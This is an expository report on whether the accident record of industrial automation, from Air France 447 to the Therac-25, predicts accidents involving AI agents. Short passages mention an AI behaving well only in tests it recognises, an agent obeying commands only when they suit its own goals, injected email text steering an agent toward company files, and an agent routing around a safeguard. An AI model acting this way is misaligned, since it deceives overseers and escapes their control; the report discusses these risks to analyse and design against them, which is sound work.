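# Limits of the industrial automation accident record as a guide to capable AI agents

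## The accident record of industrial automation and the claim drawn from it

Industrial automation is machinery and software that control aircraft, process plants, nuclear reactors, vehicles or factories within a defined task. For example, an autopilot holds a course, a plant controller holds a temperature, and a robot arm lifts parts out of a press. Engineers have relied on these systems for decades, and a public body usually investigates serious accidents. The accident record of industrial automation consists of the investigated accidents and the accident rates that agencies and manufacturers publish.

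Safety specialists often draw a general claim from this record: as automation grows more capable, its accidents become rarer, more severe, and more often due to interactions between machines, people and organisations than to a broken part. This report calls that change the expected shift. The claim has drawn new interest because of AI agents, which are language-model systems that carry out multi-step tasks by using tools, such as running code, sending messages or changing files. A language model is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict how text continues. How confidently the expected shift can be extended to AI agents depends partly on the quality of the accident record, which is uneven.

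### What investigators count

The strongest part of the accident record comes from airliners. Under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, a national authority investigates each crash without assigning blame. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) states that the French authority's sole objective is to improve aviation safety. Airlines also log their flights, so analysts can calculate the number of accidents per flight.

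Even in commercial aviation, the number of fatal accidents depends on which events are counted. *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (Airbus, 2026) covers Western-built jets with more than 40 seats since 1958 and defines a fatal accident as one that kills or seriously injures at least one person. It excludes sabotage, terrorism, suicide and any accident that investigators have not yet classified, so its figures omit the Air India crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people. On this basis, Airbus counts three fatal accidents for 2025, while IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, includes turboprops and counts eight. These differences hardly affect a sixty-year trend, but they matter a great deal for claims about a single year.

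The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigates accidents at process plants in the United States. It is an independent agency with no regulatory role, according to its *FY 2025 Performance and Accountability Report* (2026). Since March 2020, owners and operators have had to report to the CSB any accidental release that causes a death, a serious injury or substantial property damage. Painting & Coating Industry's *Reported Chemical Accidents Rise 60% Since 2021* (2026) counts 133 such releases in the CSB's database for 2025, up from 83 in 2021. However, these counts are not adjusted for the number of plants or their output, the reporting rule is recent, and the database does not show what part automation played.

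Reactor events have a severity scale instead of a rate. On the IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)*, each of the seven levels is about ten times more severe than the one below. Countries take part voluntarily, and the agency warns against using the scale to compare the safety of plants or countries. Unlike accident counts, the scale covers events in which a safeguard did not work but nobody was hurt. In May 2026, for example, the Spanish plant at Cofrentes reported that valves meant to isolate its main steam lines had been inoperable for longer than its rules allow. Of the ten newest entries on the IAEA's public list in November 2026, this was the only one about a fault in a reactor's own equipment. Most of the others involved stolen or misdelivered radioactive sources, over-exposed workers or acts of war.

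Industrial robots kill few people, and researchers have trouble finding the cases. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched accident descriptions for words such as "robot" because the official codes have no category for robots. He found 41 deaths. In 78% of them, a robot moving under its own power struck the victim, and in 59%, somebody was maintaining the robot at the time. Deaths held steady at seven to nine in each period of about five years, while yearly installations of robots worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000. This suggests that the risk per robot fell, although it compares US deaths with worldwide installations. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) found 77 robot accidents in US severe-injury reports from 2015 to 2022.

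Of these four industries, only aviation has both thorough accident investigations and a reliable accident rate. People who say the accident record shows a trend are mostly talking about airliners.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic explanation of why better automation might change the kinds of accidents that happen. She wrote mainly about process plants, with examples from the flight deck.

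The argument starts with a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and automates every task they can specify. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. This set of tasks is arbitrary, and in practice it consists of watching the system and taking over when something goes wrong.

Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and swings around the target. After years of only watching, an experienced operator may control the process like an inexperienced one. Knowledge of the plant also fades, since people recall best what they use often. The operator also lacks a feel for the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before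 their shift to acquire it. An operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time, and is likely to take over in abnormal conditions that require more skill than usual.

People also struggle to monitor automated systems. Vigilance experiments showed that even motivated people cannot stay attentive to a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Alarms can monitor the process instead, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. A good automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by correcting for it until the fault is too large to correct. If the plant installed the computer because it decides better and faster than a person, the operator cannot check its decisions as they happen.

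Bainbridge wrote that "taking away the easy parts" of a job can make the difficult parts harder. Her final irony was that the most successful systems, which seldom need a human, may need the largest investment in training. She also worried that the first generation of supervisors were relying on skills they had acquired as manual operators, which their successors would not have.

Bainbridge's argument has limits that its many later users tend to leave out. She recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and inexpensive, which largely removes the problem. Operators also stay in practice where alarms are frequent. She described a mechanism that makes a rare failure in a good system more dangerous than the same failure in a poor one, but she gave no accident rates, and the mechanism alone can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen.

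The robot-related deaths Layne studied loosely fit the mechanism. Maintenance was involved in 42% of the cases up to 2004 and 73% of those after, as one would expect if people are left to clear jams and find faults. However, the accident descriptions also grew longer from 2011, so some of the increase may reflect more detailed reporting.

### Broken parts and interaction accidents

In the simplest kind of accident a part breaks: a valve sticks, or a sensor dies. In an interaction accident each part works as designed, and the harm comes from how parts, people and organisations act on one another. The engineer Nancy Leveson made this distinction central to the field of system safety. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, passes on her first lesson: "High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." (The sociologist Charles Perrow went further, and argued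 that some technologies make such accidents unavoidable.)

Air France 447 is the case most writers cite. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when, according to BEA, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode without their usual protection against a stall, the loss of lift when a wing meets the air at too steep an angle. The copilots had no in-flight training in manual handling at high altitude. One of them pulled the nose up, the crew never recognised the stall, and the aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard. The wrong speed readings had lasted about a minute at most. The engines and control surfaces responded normally throughout, and the crew held the required licences.

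This was not quite a pure interaction accident, because the probes did fail briefly. Yet they met requirements stricter than the certification standards, and the stall warning, which fell silent whenever the measured speed dropped below 60 knots, was working as designed. Someone classifying the crash could attribute it to a blocked sensor, pilot error or training. Courts have had the same difficulty. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that a Paris appeals court held the two companies solely culpable in May 2026, three years after a lower court had found no indisputable causal link between their errors and the crash. Any claim about the share of accidents due to interaction depends on many judgements like these.

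### Three claims in one

The expected shift combines three claims, and any of them could be true without the others.

One claim drawn from the accident record is that accidents become rarer as automation improves. The usual evidence is the fatal accident rate for each generation of jet, which Airbus gives as a ten-year average per million flights. The rate is 2.45 for the early jets, 1.11 for those with better autopilots, 0.14 for those with electronic displays and flight-management computers, and 0.04 for those with fly-by-wire, in which computers pass on the pilot's commands and keep the aircraft within safe limits. The first two figures date from around 1981 and 2008, so only the last two, both for 2025, cover the same period. Airbus credits regulation, training and safety culture as well as technology.

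Another claim is that the remaining accidents are more severe. This could mean that the average accident does more harm, or that the worst possible accident does. Aviation figures for 2025 seem to fit the first reading. The Flight Safety Foundation, summarising data from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), reports that fatal accidents fell from 0.27 to 0.11 per million departures while deaths rose from 296 to 387. But 260 of those deaths came from the Air India crash, whose cause investigators had not yet determined, and one crash in one year is weak evidence about automation. Average severity can also rise because automation has removed small accidents and left the large ones unchanged, which would be an improvement.

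The remaining claim is that a larger share of accidents comes from interaction. That share can rise even when the number of interaction accidents falls. Suppose an industry has 100 accidents a year, 60 from broken parts and 40 from interaction, and better engineering cuts these to 10 and 30. The interaction share rises from 40% to 75%.

### Expected loss

To see whether the three claims together amount to more danger or less, one has to multiply. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, do this with a formula which in plain words reads:

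expected loss per task = chance of failure × chance that the failure goes uncaught × severity

Severity here is the average harm from an uncaught failure. The middle term is one minus the catch rate, which is the share of dangerous actions that a supervisor stops before they take effect. A supervisor is a person or program that watches the automation and can stop or correct it.

A hypothetical example shows how expected loss can rise even as failures become rarer. A paint plant's old controller spoils 1 batch in 100, the operator catches 95% of the bad ones, and each one that escapes costs $1,000. The expected loss is 0.01 × 0.05 × $1,000, or $0.50 a batch. The plant then buys a controller that spoils only 1 batch in 1,000. Because bad batches are now so rare, the operator looks less closely and catches only 60% of them. The remaining errors are also subtler, so they get further before a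 customer notices, and each costs $2,000. The expected loss is now 0.001 × 0.40 × $2,000, or $0.80 a batch, which is 60% higher than before even though the controller fails a tenth as often.

| | Old controller | New controller |
|---|---|---|
| Bad batches a year | 1,000 | 100 |
| Escaped batches a year | 50 | 40 |
| Cost of each | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Loss a year | $50,000 | $80,000 |

If the cost per escaped batch had stayed at $1,000, the yearly loss would have fallen to $40,000. At the higher cost, the plant breaks even if its operator still catches 75% of failures. The fall in failures is a real gain, and the product of the operator's miss rate and the cost per escaped batch has to rise more than tenfold to outweigh it.

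Srivastava and Sah derive the formula from assumptions that do not always hold. They assume that harm occurs only after a failure. "Failure" must therefore cover any dangerous action, because limiting it to broken parts would exclude interaction accidents. They also assume that the level of automation does not affect the chance of failure, though they acknowledge that firms may test highly automated systems more thoroughly. They illustrate the formula with Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after new software reactivated dormant code. From that single loss they infer a 98% chance of failure per deployment, but one loss is not enough to estimate its probability. The case is more useful for the formula's middle term, because the orders ran for 45 minutes before anyone stopped them.

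### How AI agents differ

In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors* to see how far their findings apply to office software. They concluded that the findings do not apply directly to office work because the research mostly concerns people controlling physical systems, often in emergencies. Some findings, such as the gradual loss of skill, do appear relevant.

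AI agents differ even more from cockpit automation. The four most important differences each affect a different part of the expected loss. In the table, certification means formal approval by an authority, based on evidence, before a system may enter use. An operating envelope is the stated set of conditions within which designers have shown that a system works.

| | Industrial automation | AI agents | What it bears on |
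|---|---|---|---|
| Source of behaviour | Programmed to a specification; certified in fields such as aviation | Learned from data | How well anyone knows the chance of failure before use |
| Range of work | Narrow: one defined task inside an operating envelope | General: many kinds of task | Which failures can occur, and how severe they are |
| Repeatability | Same input, normally same result | Nondeterministic: results can differ on the same input | Whether a passed test predicts the next run |
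| Supervisor | Trained, often licensed | Mostly users with no training in supervising | The catch rate |

The left-hand column describes airliners and reactors better than it describes the rest of the accident record, with cars the obvious exception. Dobbe recounts the May 2016 crash near Williston, Florida, in which a Tesla using its "Autopilot" feature drove into a truck crossing the highway. The Tesla's driver, an ordinary motorist supervising the feature, died. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the design let the driver disengage from driving for long periods and use the feature in ways that Tesla's guidance advised against.

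## The view that the lessons carry over to AI agents

Researchers in system safety accept that AI agents differ from autopilots and plant controllers but deny that this makes the accident record obsolete. They count the people and organisations around a machine as parts of the system. The language model inside an agent is new, but researchers have studied for decades how managers who set release dates, staff who approve a machine's actions and vendors who handle complaints let accidents happen.

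Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, uses two examples to illustrate Leveson's lesson that reliability and safety are different properties. An accurate facial recognition system can make it easier to persecute a group of people. Weather forecasts for aviation are often wrong, but flights stay safe because crews check the forecasts against live measurements and train for sudden changes. If he is right, testing a model in isolation cannot settle whether a deployment is safe.

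### The unlearned lessons

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) make a detailed case for this view in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They reject the assumption that AI is "a completely novel or alien technology" and that engineers must work out from scratch how to make it safe. Conventional machines also behave in ways that nobody expected. On one Space Shuttle mission, for example, a crack turned a diode into a capacitor, and the control modules then got different readings from the same sensors. They also think this assumption does harm, because it has led many developers to stop writing down what their software must do before they build it.

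Kroll and colleagues list six lessons that organisations keep failing to learn from disasters. One concerns how organisations perceive risk. Managers often multiply the small failure probabilities of separate parts and ignore the tiny result, but this calculation leaves out interactions between parts and poor maintenance. Organisations also fail to act on warnings. Before the Challenger shuttle exploded in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly objected to launching below the temperature for which the rockets were designed, but NASA and its contractor went ahead. Kroll and colleagues see the same error in AI when companies treat good scores on standard tests as evidence of safety.

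Incentives, haste and a dislike of bad news make this worse. Business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on the 737 MAX. When a stress test by Silicon Valley Bank's risk staff showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank, it changed the assumptions in its risk model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later.

Another lesson is that designers tend to shift responsibility onto whoever operates the system. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the car's software had also failed to recognise the victim. A vendor does something similar if it asks users to approve each of an agent's actions and then treats their approval as accepting the blame.

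Kroll and colleagues propose traceability as the remedy for unclear responsibility, meaning that investigators can follow a system's behaviour back to the requirement or decision behind it. Aircraft carry flight recorders for this purpose. Software developers keep complete histories of their code but seldom record why its requirements changed. By this standard, an agent's log would have to show the commands it ran, who gave it its permissions, and on what evidence they did so. Records help only if people use them to make decisions, and Kroll and colleagues warn that documentation easily becomes a ritual.

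Their best evidence that such practices suit modern software is site reliability engineering, which large technology companies use to keep online services running. Teams agree in advance how much downtime they will tolerate, and they delay new features once a service exceeds that limit. This works because leaders commit to the rule before a particular launch is at stake, and because outages cost the company money. It is an imperfect precedent for AI agents because it concerns reliability, which the same researchers distinguish from safety, and because an agent may harm people whose losses cost the company nothing. Kroll and colleagues accept that regulation may then have to give companies the incentive.

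### Accidents as failures of control

Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), gives these lessons a more exact form. It treats an accident as a failure to keep a process within safe limits. According to Dobbe, whose 2022 chapter adapts STAMP to AI, a controller can be a person or a machine and needs four things: a goal that includes the safety limits, a way to act on the process, a way to observe its state, and an adequate model of how it behaves. Accidents often happen when the controller's model of the process is wrong, as it was for the crew of Air France 447.

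Engineers apply STAMP through a four-step procedure called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis). Suppose a firm lets an AI agent pay its suppliers' invoices while a clerk supervises.

1. The analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Here the loss is money sent to a fraudster, and the hazard is that the agent can pay an account nobody has verified.
2. The analyst maps who controls what and what feedback they get. The clerk can stop the agent, the agent instructs the bank, and the clerk sees a summary written by the agent.
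3. For each control action, the analyst considers four ways it could be unsafe. The clerk might fail to stop the agent, stop it when stopping does harm, stop it too late, or let it restart too soon.
4. The analyst looks for reasons why each of these might happen. The clerk might not stop the agent because its summary says that every invoice matched an order.

The firm could then have the bank refuse payments to any account that is not on a list the agent cannot edit. Nobody needs to know how often the agent makes mistakes, or whether a given mistake comes from a bug, a learned habit or a forged invoice. This is the best argument for the view, because the safeguard works even though the agent is learned and nondeterministic.

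Researchers have begun to apply the method to AI. Dobbe uses it to explain how Dutch authorities, relying partly on a risk-classification system, wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud. The system drew on illegitimate data, nobody had modelled what a false accusation would do to a family, and there were no safeguards. Unlike an AI agent, however, the system only advised officials and took no action itself.

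*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) deals more directly with agents. Its table lists ways a human controller could lose control of a process that contains an AI. The AI may act faster than the controller can respond. The organisation may depend on it too heavily to switch it off. Regulators may relax the rules after a quiet period that was due more to luck than to safety. The AI may also behave well in tests because it recognises them as tests.

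Barrett and colleagues tried the table on an imaginary intelligence agency whose agent monitors chats for bomb threats, and found it easy to apply. This shows that analysts can use the table, but not that it would help them find hazards other methods miss, because Barrett and colleagues didn't compare it with other methods. The study also doesn't cover groups of interacting agents or any stage before a system enters use.

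### The Therac-25

System-safety researchers expect to see more accidents like those involving the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). The machine gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and regulators' files.

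The Therac-25 treated patients with either electrons or X-rays, which required a beam about 100 times stronger. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path for each mode. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive a huge dose. The earlier Therac-20 guarded against this with separate protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, which block an action until conditions are safe, but on the Therac-25 AECL relied mainly on software checks. One programmer had written the software, partly by reusing code from older machines. AECL excluded software errors from its 1983 safety analysis, yet put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

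Operators grew used to malfunctions. One therapist reported about 40 on some days, and operators could resume treatment after most of them with a single keystroke. In Hamilton, Ontario, an operator resumed treatment four times because the display indicated that the patient had received no dose. An AECL technician later estimated the dose at 13,000 to 17,000 rads, compared with a normal dose of about 200. AECL suspected a faulty switch but could not reproduce the fault. It still told hospitals that its modifications had cut the hazard rate at least 100,000-fold. When a hospital in Yakima, Washington, reported a suspicious injury, AECL replied that the machine could not have caused it and that there had apparently been no similar cases.

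Two patients in Tyler, Texas, then died from overdoses they received in March and April 1986. Each time, the operator had typed the wrong mode and corrected it quickly, and the machine did not register the correction properly. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could reproduce the fault. The Therac-20 contained the same error, but its protective circuits kept the beam off, so the error only blew fuses.

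Each step has a plausible counterpart in the imaginary firm whose agent pays invoices.

| Therac-25 | Counterpart with an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Software checks replaced hardware interlocks | The firm drops the bank's payment limit and relies on written instructions to the agent |
| The safety analysis excluded software errors | The risk assessment covers outages and stolen passwords but assumes that the agent follows instructions |
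| AECL reused code from older machines | The firm trusts the model with payments because it worked well when it only answered questions |
| Operators routinely resumed after malfunctions | The clerk approves dozens of requests a day without reading them |
| AECL told hospitals that overdoses were impossible | The vendor treats each wrong payment as a customer's mistake and tells no other customer |
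| AECL fixed one suspected fault at a time | The vendor adds an instruction against the latest mistake |

The comparison fails in two ways. First, once Hager knew the right keystrokes, he could trigger the fault at will, whereas an agent may not repeat an error when given the same instructions. A vendor could then dismiss a true report even more easily than AECL did. Second, AECL's engineers could state exactly that the danger was a strong beam with the turntable out of place. A firm can be as exact about payments to unknown accounts, but it would struggle to specify the dangerous actions of an agent that negotiates contracts by email.

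In his 2025 paper, Dobbe argues that the old lessons carry over, and he concludes from this second difficulty that one of them is to keep general-purpose AI out of some kinds of work. Physical materials limit what a mechanical engineer can build, while software has no such limit and tends to grow until nobody understands it. Leveson calls this the "curse of flexibility", and Dobbe regards general-purpose AI as its extreme case. He calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron and suggests that many safety-critical jobs should go to simpler systems.

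### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish progress in AI methods from the development of applications and from their adoption. These processes move at different speeds, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect large economic and social effects to take decades. They expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. They argue that the remedies for accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment (an AI's pursuit of goals its developers did not intend) look very different if AI is not treated as exceptional.

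This version depends on a forecast of how fast organisations will adopt agents, which Kroll and colleagues do not need. Airlines had some sixty years to bring their fatal accident rate down. If organisations adopt agents slowly, they may have time to learn in the same way, but if they adopt them quickly, they could repeat the early part of the accident record on a much larger scale. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control is sufficient without alignment, which means AI having the goals its developers intended.

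Leveson's method can at least describe an agent that resists control. Barrett and colleagues include an agent that obeys commands only when doing so suits its own goals. They leave open whether the method extends to AI far more capable than today's. They suggest that if such AI proved impossible to control, the analysis might still be useful because it could show designers that they should not build it.

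### What the lessons can predict

A critic can reply that this is too general to predict much. Haste, bad incentives and suppressed warnings are common, and Kroll and colleagues themselves find the preconditions of disaster throughout the information technology sector. Most firms with these faults never have a disaster. Kroll and colleagues chose their cases from known failures, so they cannot say how often the same faults did no harm.

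Leveson's method has a similar gap by design. She holds that accident probabilities in complex systems are unknowable, so her method identifies hazards and safeguards but doesn't estimate an accident rate. It can show how a dangerous action might get past a supervisor, but it doesn't quantify any term of the expected loss, so it gives no reason to expect that agents' accidents will be rarer or more severe. It does seem to support the claim that more of them will come from interaction, but partly by definition, because it treats every accident as a failure of control across a whole system and so finds interaction in all of them.

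The researchers also disagree about whether extra safeguards help. Perrow thought that added controls could make a system more complex and so more dangerous. Leveson argues, and Kroll and colleagues agree, that controls help if engineers derive them from an explicit model of the system and keep checking them against it. Removing a hazard is better still, since it can reduce both risk and complexity. The dispute bears on the practice of having a second AI monitor an agent.

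Defenders of the view can answer that its purpose is to prevent accidents, not to forecast them. AECL's precise probability estimate was worse than no estimate. The two Therac machines shared a software error, but the one with independent protection injured nobody, so knowing the design was more informative than knowing the estimated rate. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) offers some support. It reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology and finds that such comparisons can supply concepts and warnings even when the two fields differ greatly. Hatz adds that copying a policy directly requires a closer likeness, and the same presumably applies to borrowing an accident rate.

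There is some evidence that organisational lessons can change how often accidents happen. Kroll and colleagues cite SUBSAFE, the US Navy's quality assurance programme for submarine hulls. By their account, the Navy has lost only one covered submarine in an accident since the programme began. That was the USS *Scorpion*, which had been rushed back into service after the Navy cut safety work from its overhaul. The record is impressive, but it comes from a small fleet and concerns a hazard that engineers could specify exactly.

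## The view that AI agents will make the pattern worse

SUBSAFE suggests that a careful organisation can nearly eliminate some accidents. More pessimistic researchers, most of whom build on the work of Charles Perrow, think that care is not enough in certain kinds of system and that AI is creating more such systems. If they are right, the worst accidents involving AI agents will be harder to foresee, and possibly larger, than the accident record suggests.

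### Perrow's theory

Perrow developed normal accident theory after more than half the reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Perrow's *Accidents, Normal* traces the meltdown to four failures. Three had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and the operators could easily have handled any one alone. Together, the four failures produced correct but misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. Perrow thinks the whole core could have melted without the insight of someone who arrived about two hours into the accident.

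Perrow called this a system accident, in which small failures interact in ways that designers did not anticipate and that procedures and training did not cover. This is almost the same as an interaction accident, except that Perrow's cases begin with a failure. He held that two properties together make a system prone to such accidents.

One property is interactive complexity. The parts of a complex system share components, so one failure can disable several functions, and the parts also affect each other through feedback loops. Operators have to infer what is happening from indirect readings and understand only some of it. The other property is tight coupling, meaning the system has little slack. Steps must follow a fixed order without delay, only one method works, and the only buffers are those the designers built in. Perrow placed whole industries on a chart with these two axes.

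| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |
| Loose coupling | Assembly lines, most manufacturing | Universities, research firms |

His argument that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems has three steps. Equipment, procedures and people are all imperfect, so small failures will keep happening. In a complex system, nobody can foresee all the ways these failures might combine. A system with 20 parts has 190 possible pairs of failures and 1,140 possible sets of three, while a system with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 sets of three. Finally, tight coupling lets the trouble spread before anyone understands it.

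This is also why Perrow distrusted added safeguards. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where part of the core melted in 1966 after a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant. Reorganising the staff does not solve the problem either. Tight coupling requires central control, because there is no time for discussion, but complexity requires freedom for the people closest to the process, because only they can make sense of an odd combination of faults. Perrow doubted that an organisation could have both.

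By "normal", Perrow meant that such accidents are inherent in the system, and he thought they were rare. He didn't count Chernobyl, Bhopal or Challenger among them, because he thought people could have avoided all three. Catastrophes are rarer still, because a large release of poison becomes one only when the wind is wrong and an unwarned population is nearby. After the Bhopal gas leak in India, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly, but those conditions were absent each time. Perrow's theory implies that care cannot prevent every accident, but it doesn't give an accident rate. For systems that could kill hundreds of people at once, he recommended abandoning them, scaling them back, or redesigning them to be simpler and more loosely coupled.

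### Opacity, speed and haste

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argued that many AI applications may be more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. His first reason was opacity, since engineers often cannot tell whether an error came from a sensor, the training data or an attacker. They may also not know what a near miss would look like, and would then lack the warnings that other industries learn from.

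He is also concerned about speed. In fast markets, cyberspace or combat, an error can take effect before a supervisor can stop it. Extra monitoring software adds parts that can fail unnoticed, and it can encourage automation bias, the habit of accepting an automated system's output despite available evidence against it.

Organisations also have aims that compete with safety. A team facing a deadline may not want to report an anomaly that looks minor, and a company may keep an incident secret because the details would reveal how its system works. Commercial or military rivalry adds to the time pressure. Perrow thought a pure system accident could happen without such pressures, but they produce more of the small failures that can combine into an accident.

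Maas allowed two exceptions. The first is when a slow human organisation acts on an AI's output, as when a court considers a risk score, because people have time to spot errors. The second is in fields such as healthcare and transport, where everyone involved has an interest in safety and in sharing lessons. AI agents weaken the first exception because they act on their own output.

In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) considered AI complex but not yet tightly coupled, because few systems connected one model to another. They expected such connections to become more common, and agents that call other agents are the kind they had in mind. They added two features to Perrow's axes. AI is easy to obtain, whereas few people can build a reactor, so AI failures can start anywhere. AI is also incomplete, meaning that it reaches only a certain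 level of accuracy and may fail on material unlike its training data.

They also gave an example of how AI can become more complex as it improves. Older translation programs worked in separate steps, and engineers could check the result of each one. Newer programs use a single model for the whole task, which removes these checkpoints. However, their examples of harm are mostly simple failures. When a child asked a voice assistant for a song and got pornography, the most likely explanation is that a single part failed to recognize the request correctly. Such cases do not show that AI is already having system accidents.

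Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, turned the theory into a scoring scheme. Analysts rate the coupling and complexity around an AI component, and a table converts the ratings into a risk from low to catastrophic. They also ask whether a person could intervene in time, which depends on four things:

- how long the AI's output takes to have an effect
- how much of the system's state the person can see
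- how often and how closely the person looks
- whether the person can correct the problem once they find it

These conditions largely determine the catch rate. An agent can do badly on all four, because it may act within seconds, report only a summary, run unattended and take actions that nobody can undo.

Severity is harder to score. Williams and Yampolskiy estimated that a robot vacuum cleaner could do at most a few hundred dollars of damage. Before they had finished the paper, a similar robot got tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, and paramedics had to free the person. An agent with access to a company's email and files has far more ways to cause harm that an analyst doesn't foresee.

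### Rare, large cascades

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, reach a similar conclusion from the study of complex systems, such as financial markets and power grids, whose behaviour is hard to infer from their parts. When two networks depend on each other, a small failure can pass back and forth between them. For example, a power cut can disrupt the internet, which can cause more power cuts. Kolt and colleagues argue that AI is vulnerable in the same way, because many products are built on the same model and may share its flaws, and because companies are connecting AI to infrastructure. They expect AI in closed or weakly connected settings to be less dangerous.

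*The CASE Framework* (2026) applies a related idea from physics to groups of agents. The idea is that coupled systems can drift towards a state in which a small disturbance may set off an avalanche of any size. If this is true of agents, a record of small failures would be a poor guide to the size of the next one.

A firm's own record of agent failures can badly understate their average cost. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 agent failures cost $1,000 each, and the remaining one sets off a cascade that costs $10 million. The average cost is about $11,000. A firm that has seen 100 failures has about a 90% chance of having seen no cascade, in which case it would estimate the average at $1,000. That estimate, and so the firm's estimate of expected loss, would be too low by a factor of 11.

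Kolt and colleagues conclude from this that regulators should act before they have complete evidence, as health officials do in a pandemic. But their argument for large cascades relies mainly on analogy with other networks. They do not measure how the sizes of AI failures are distributed, so they cannot say how common the $10 million case is.

### An agent on Perrow's two axes

An agent that reads an employee's email, runs code on the company's computers and calls other agents for help has complex interactions by most of Perrow's criteria. The same model reads the messages, chooses the actions and writes the report, so one misunderstanding can affect all three. An email from a stranger may contain text that the agent treats as an instruction, which gives the stranger a way to reach the company's files. Agents also work from files that other agents have written, which can create feedback loops.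 The employee sees only a summary of the work.

An AI agent is tightly coupled in some ways and loosely coupled in others. A sent email takes effect at once, and a deleted file may be gone for good. However, an agent can usually wait, reorder its steps or try another method, which a reactor often cannot do. That flexibility loosens the coupling but adds complexity, because an agent that finds a way around a broken tool might also find a way around a safeguard.

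Much therefore depends on how the company sets the agent up.

| Design choice | Complexity | Coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Hold outgoing email for an hour | Little change | Looser, because someone can cancel it |
| Run code on a copy of the files | Lower, because fewer errors reach live systems | Looser |
| Stop the agent that reads outside email from running code | Lower, because a stranger's text has fewer routes to the files | Little change |
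| Let agents call each other and share files | Higher | Tighter, if each acts at once on the others' output |
| Use one model for every agent and for their monitor | Higher, because one flaw can affect all of them | Little change |
| Ask the employee to confirm each action | Little change | Looser, if the employee reads the request |

Bianchi and colleagues recommend confirmation screens for this reason, and Maas recommends slower systems and a variety of designs. But these measures take time or money, and firms buy agents partly to save both. The view that agents will make the pattern worse is thus partly a prediction that firms will choose the faster, more connected designs.

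Placing AI agents on the chart as a single group would be a mistake. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticise Perrow for doing this with industries. He called space missions tightly coupled, for instance, although spacecraft designers prefer loose coupling. Perrow admitted he might have inferred an industry's position partly from how often it had accidents, which would make the argument circular.

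### Organisations that seldom fail

Researchers developed high-reliability theory, in reply to Perrow, by studying organisations that run hazardous systems for years with few serious accidents. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes work aboard US Navy aircraft carriers, part of a study that also covered air traffic control and a Californian electricity grid. Carrier crews launch and land jets on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel and weapons. The crew is young, half the officers leave each year, and nobody aboard knows every task.

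Rochlin and colleagues credit constant training, and describe the ship as "one gigantic school". Even the most junior sailor on the flight deck must stop flights if they see a danger, and is not punished for being wrong. This seems to answer Perrow's doubt about combining central control with freedom on the spot, because the crew share goals and procedures but the person nearest the danger can act. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, though these counts are not adjusted for changes in how much the Navy flew.

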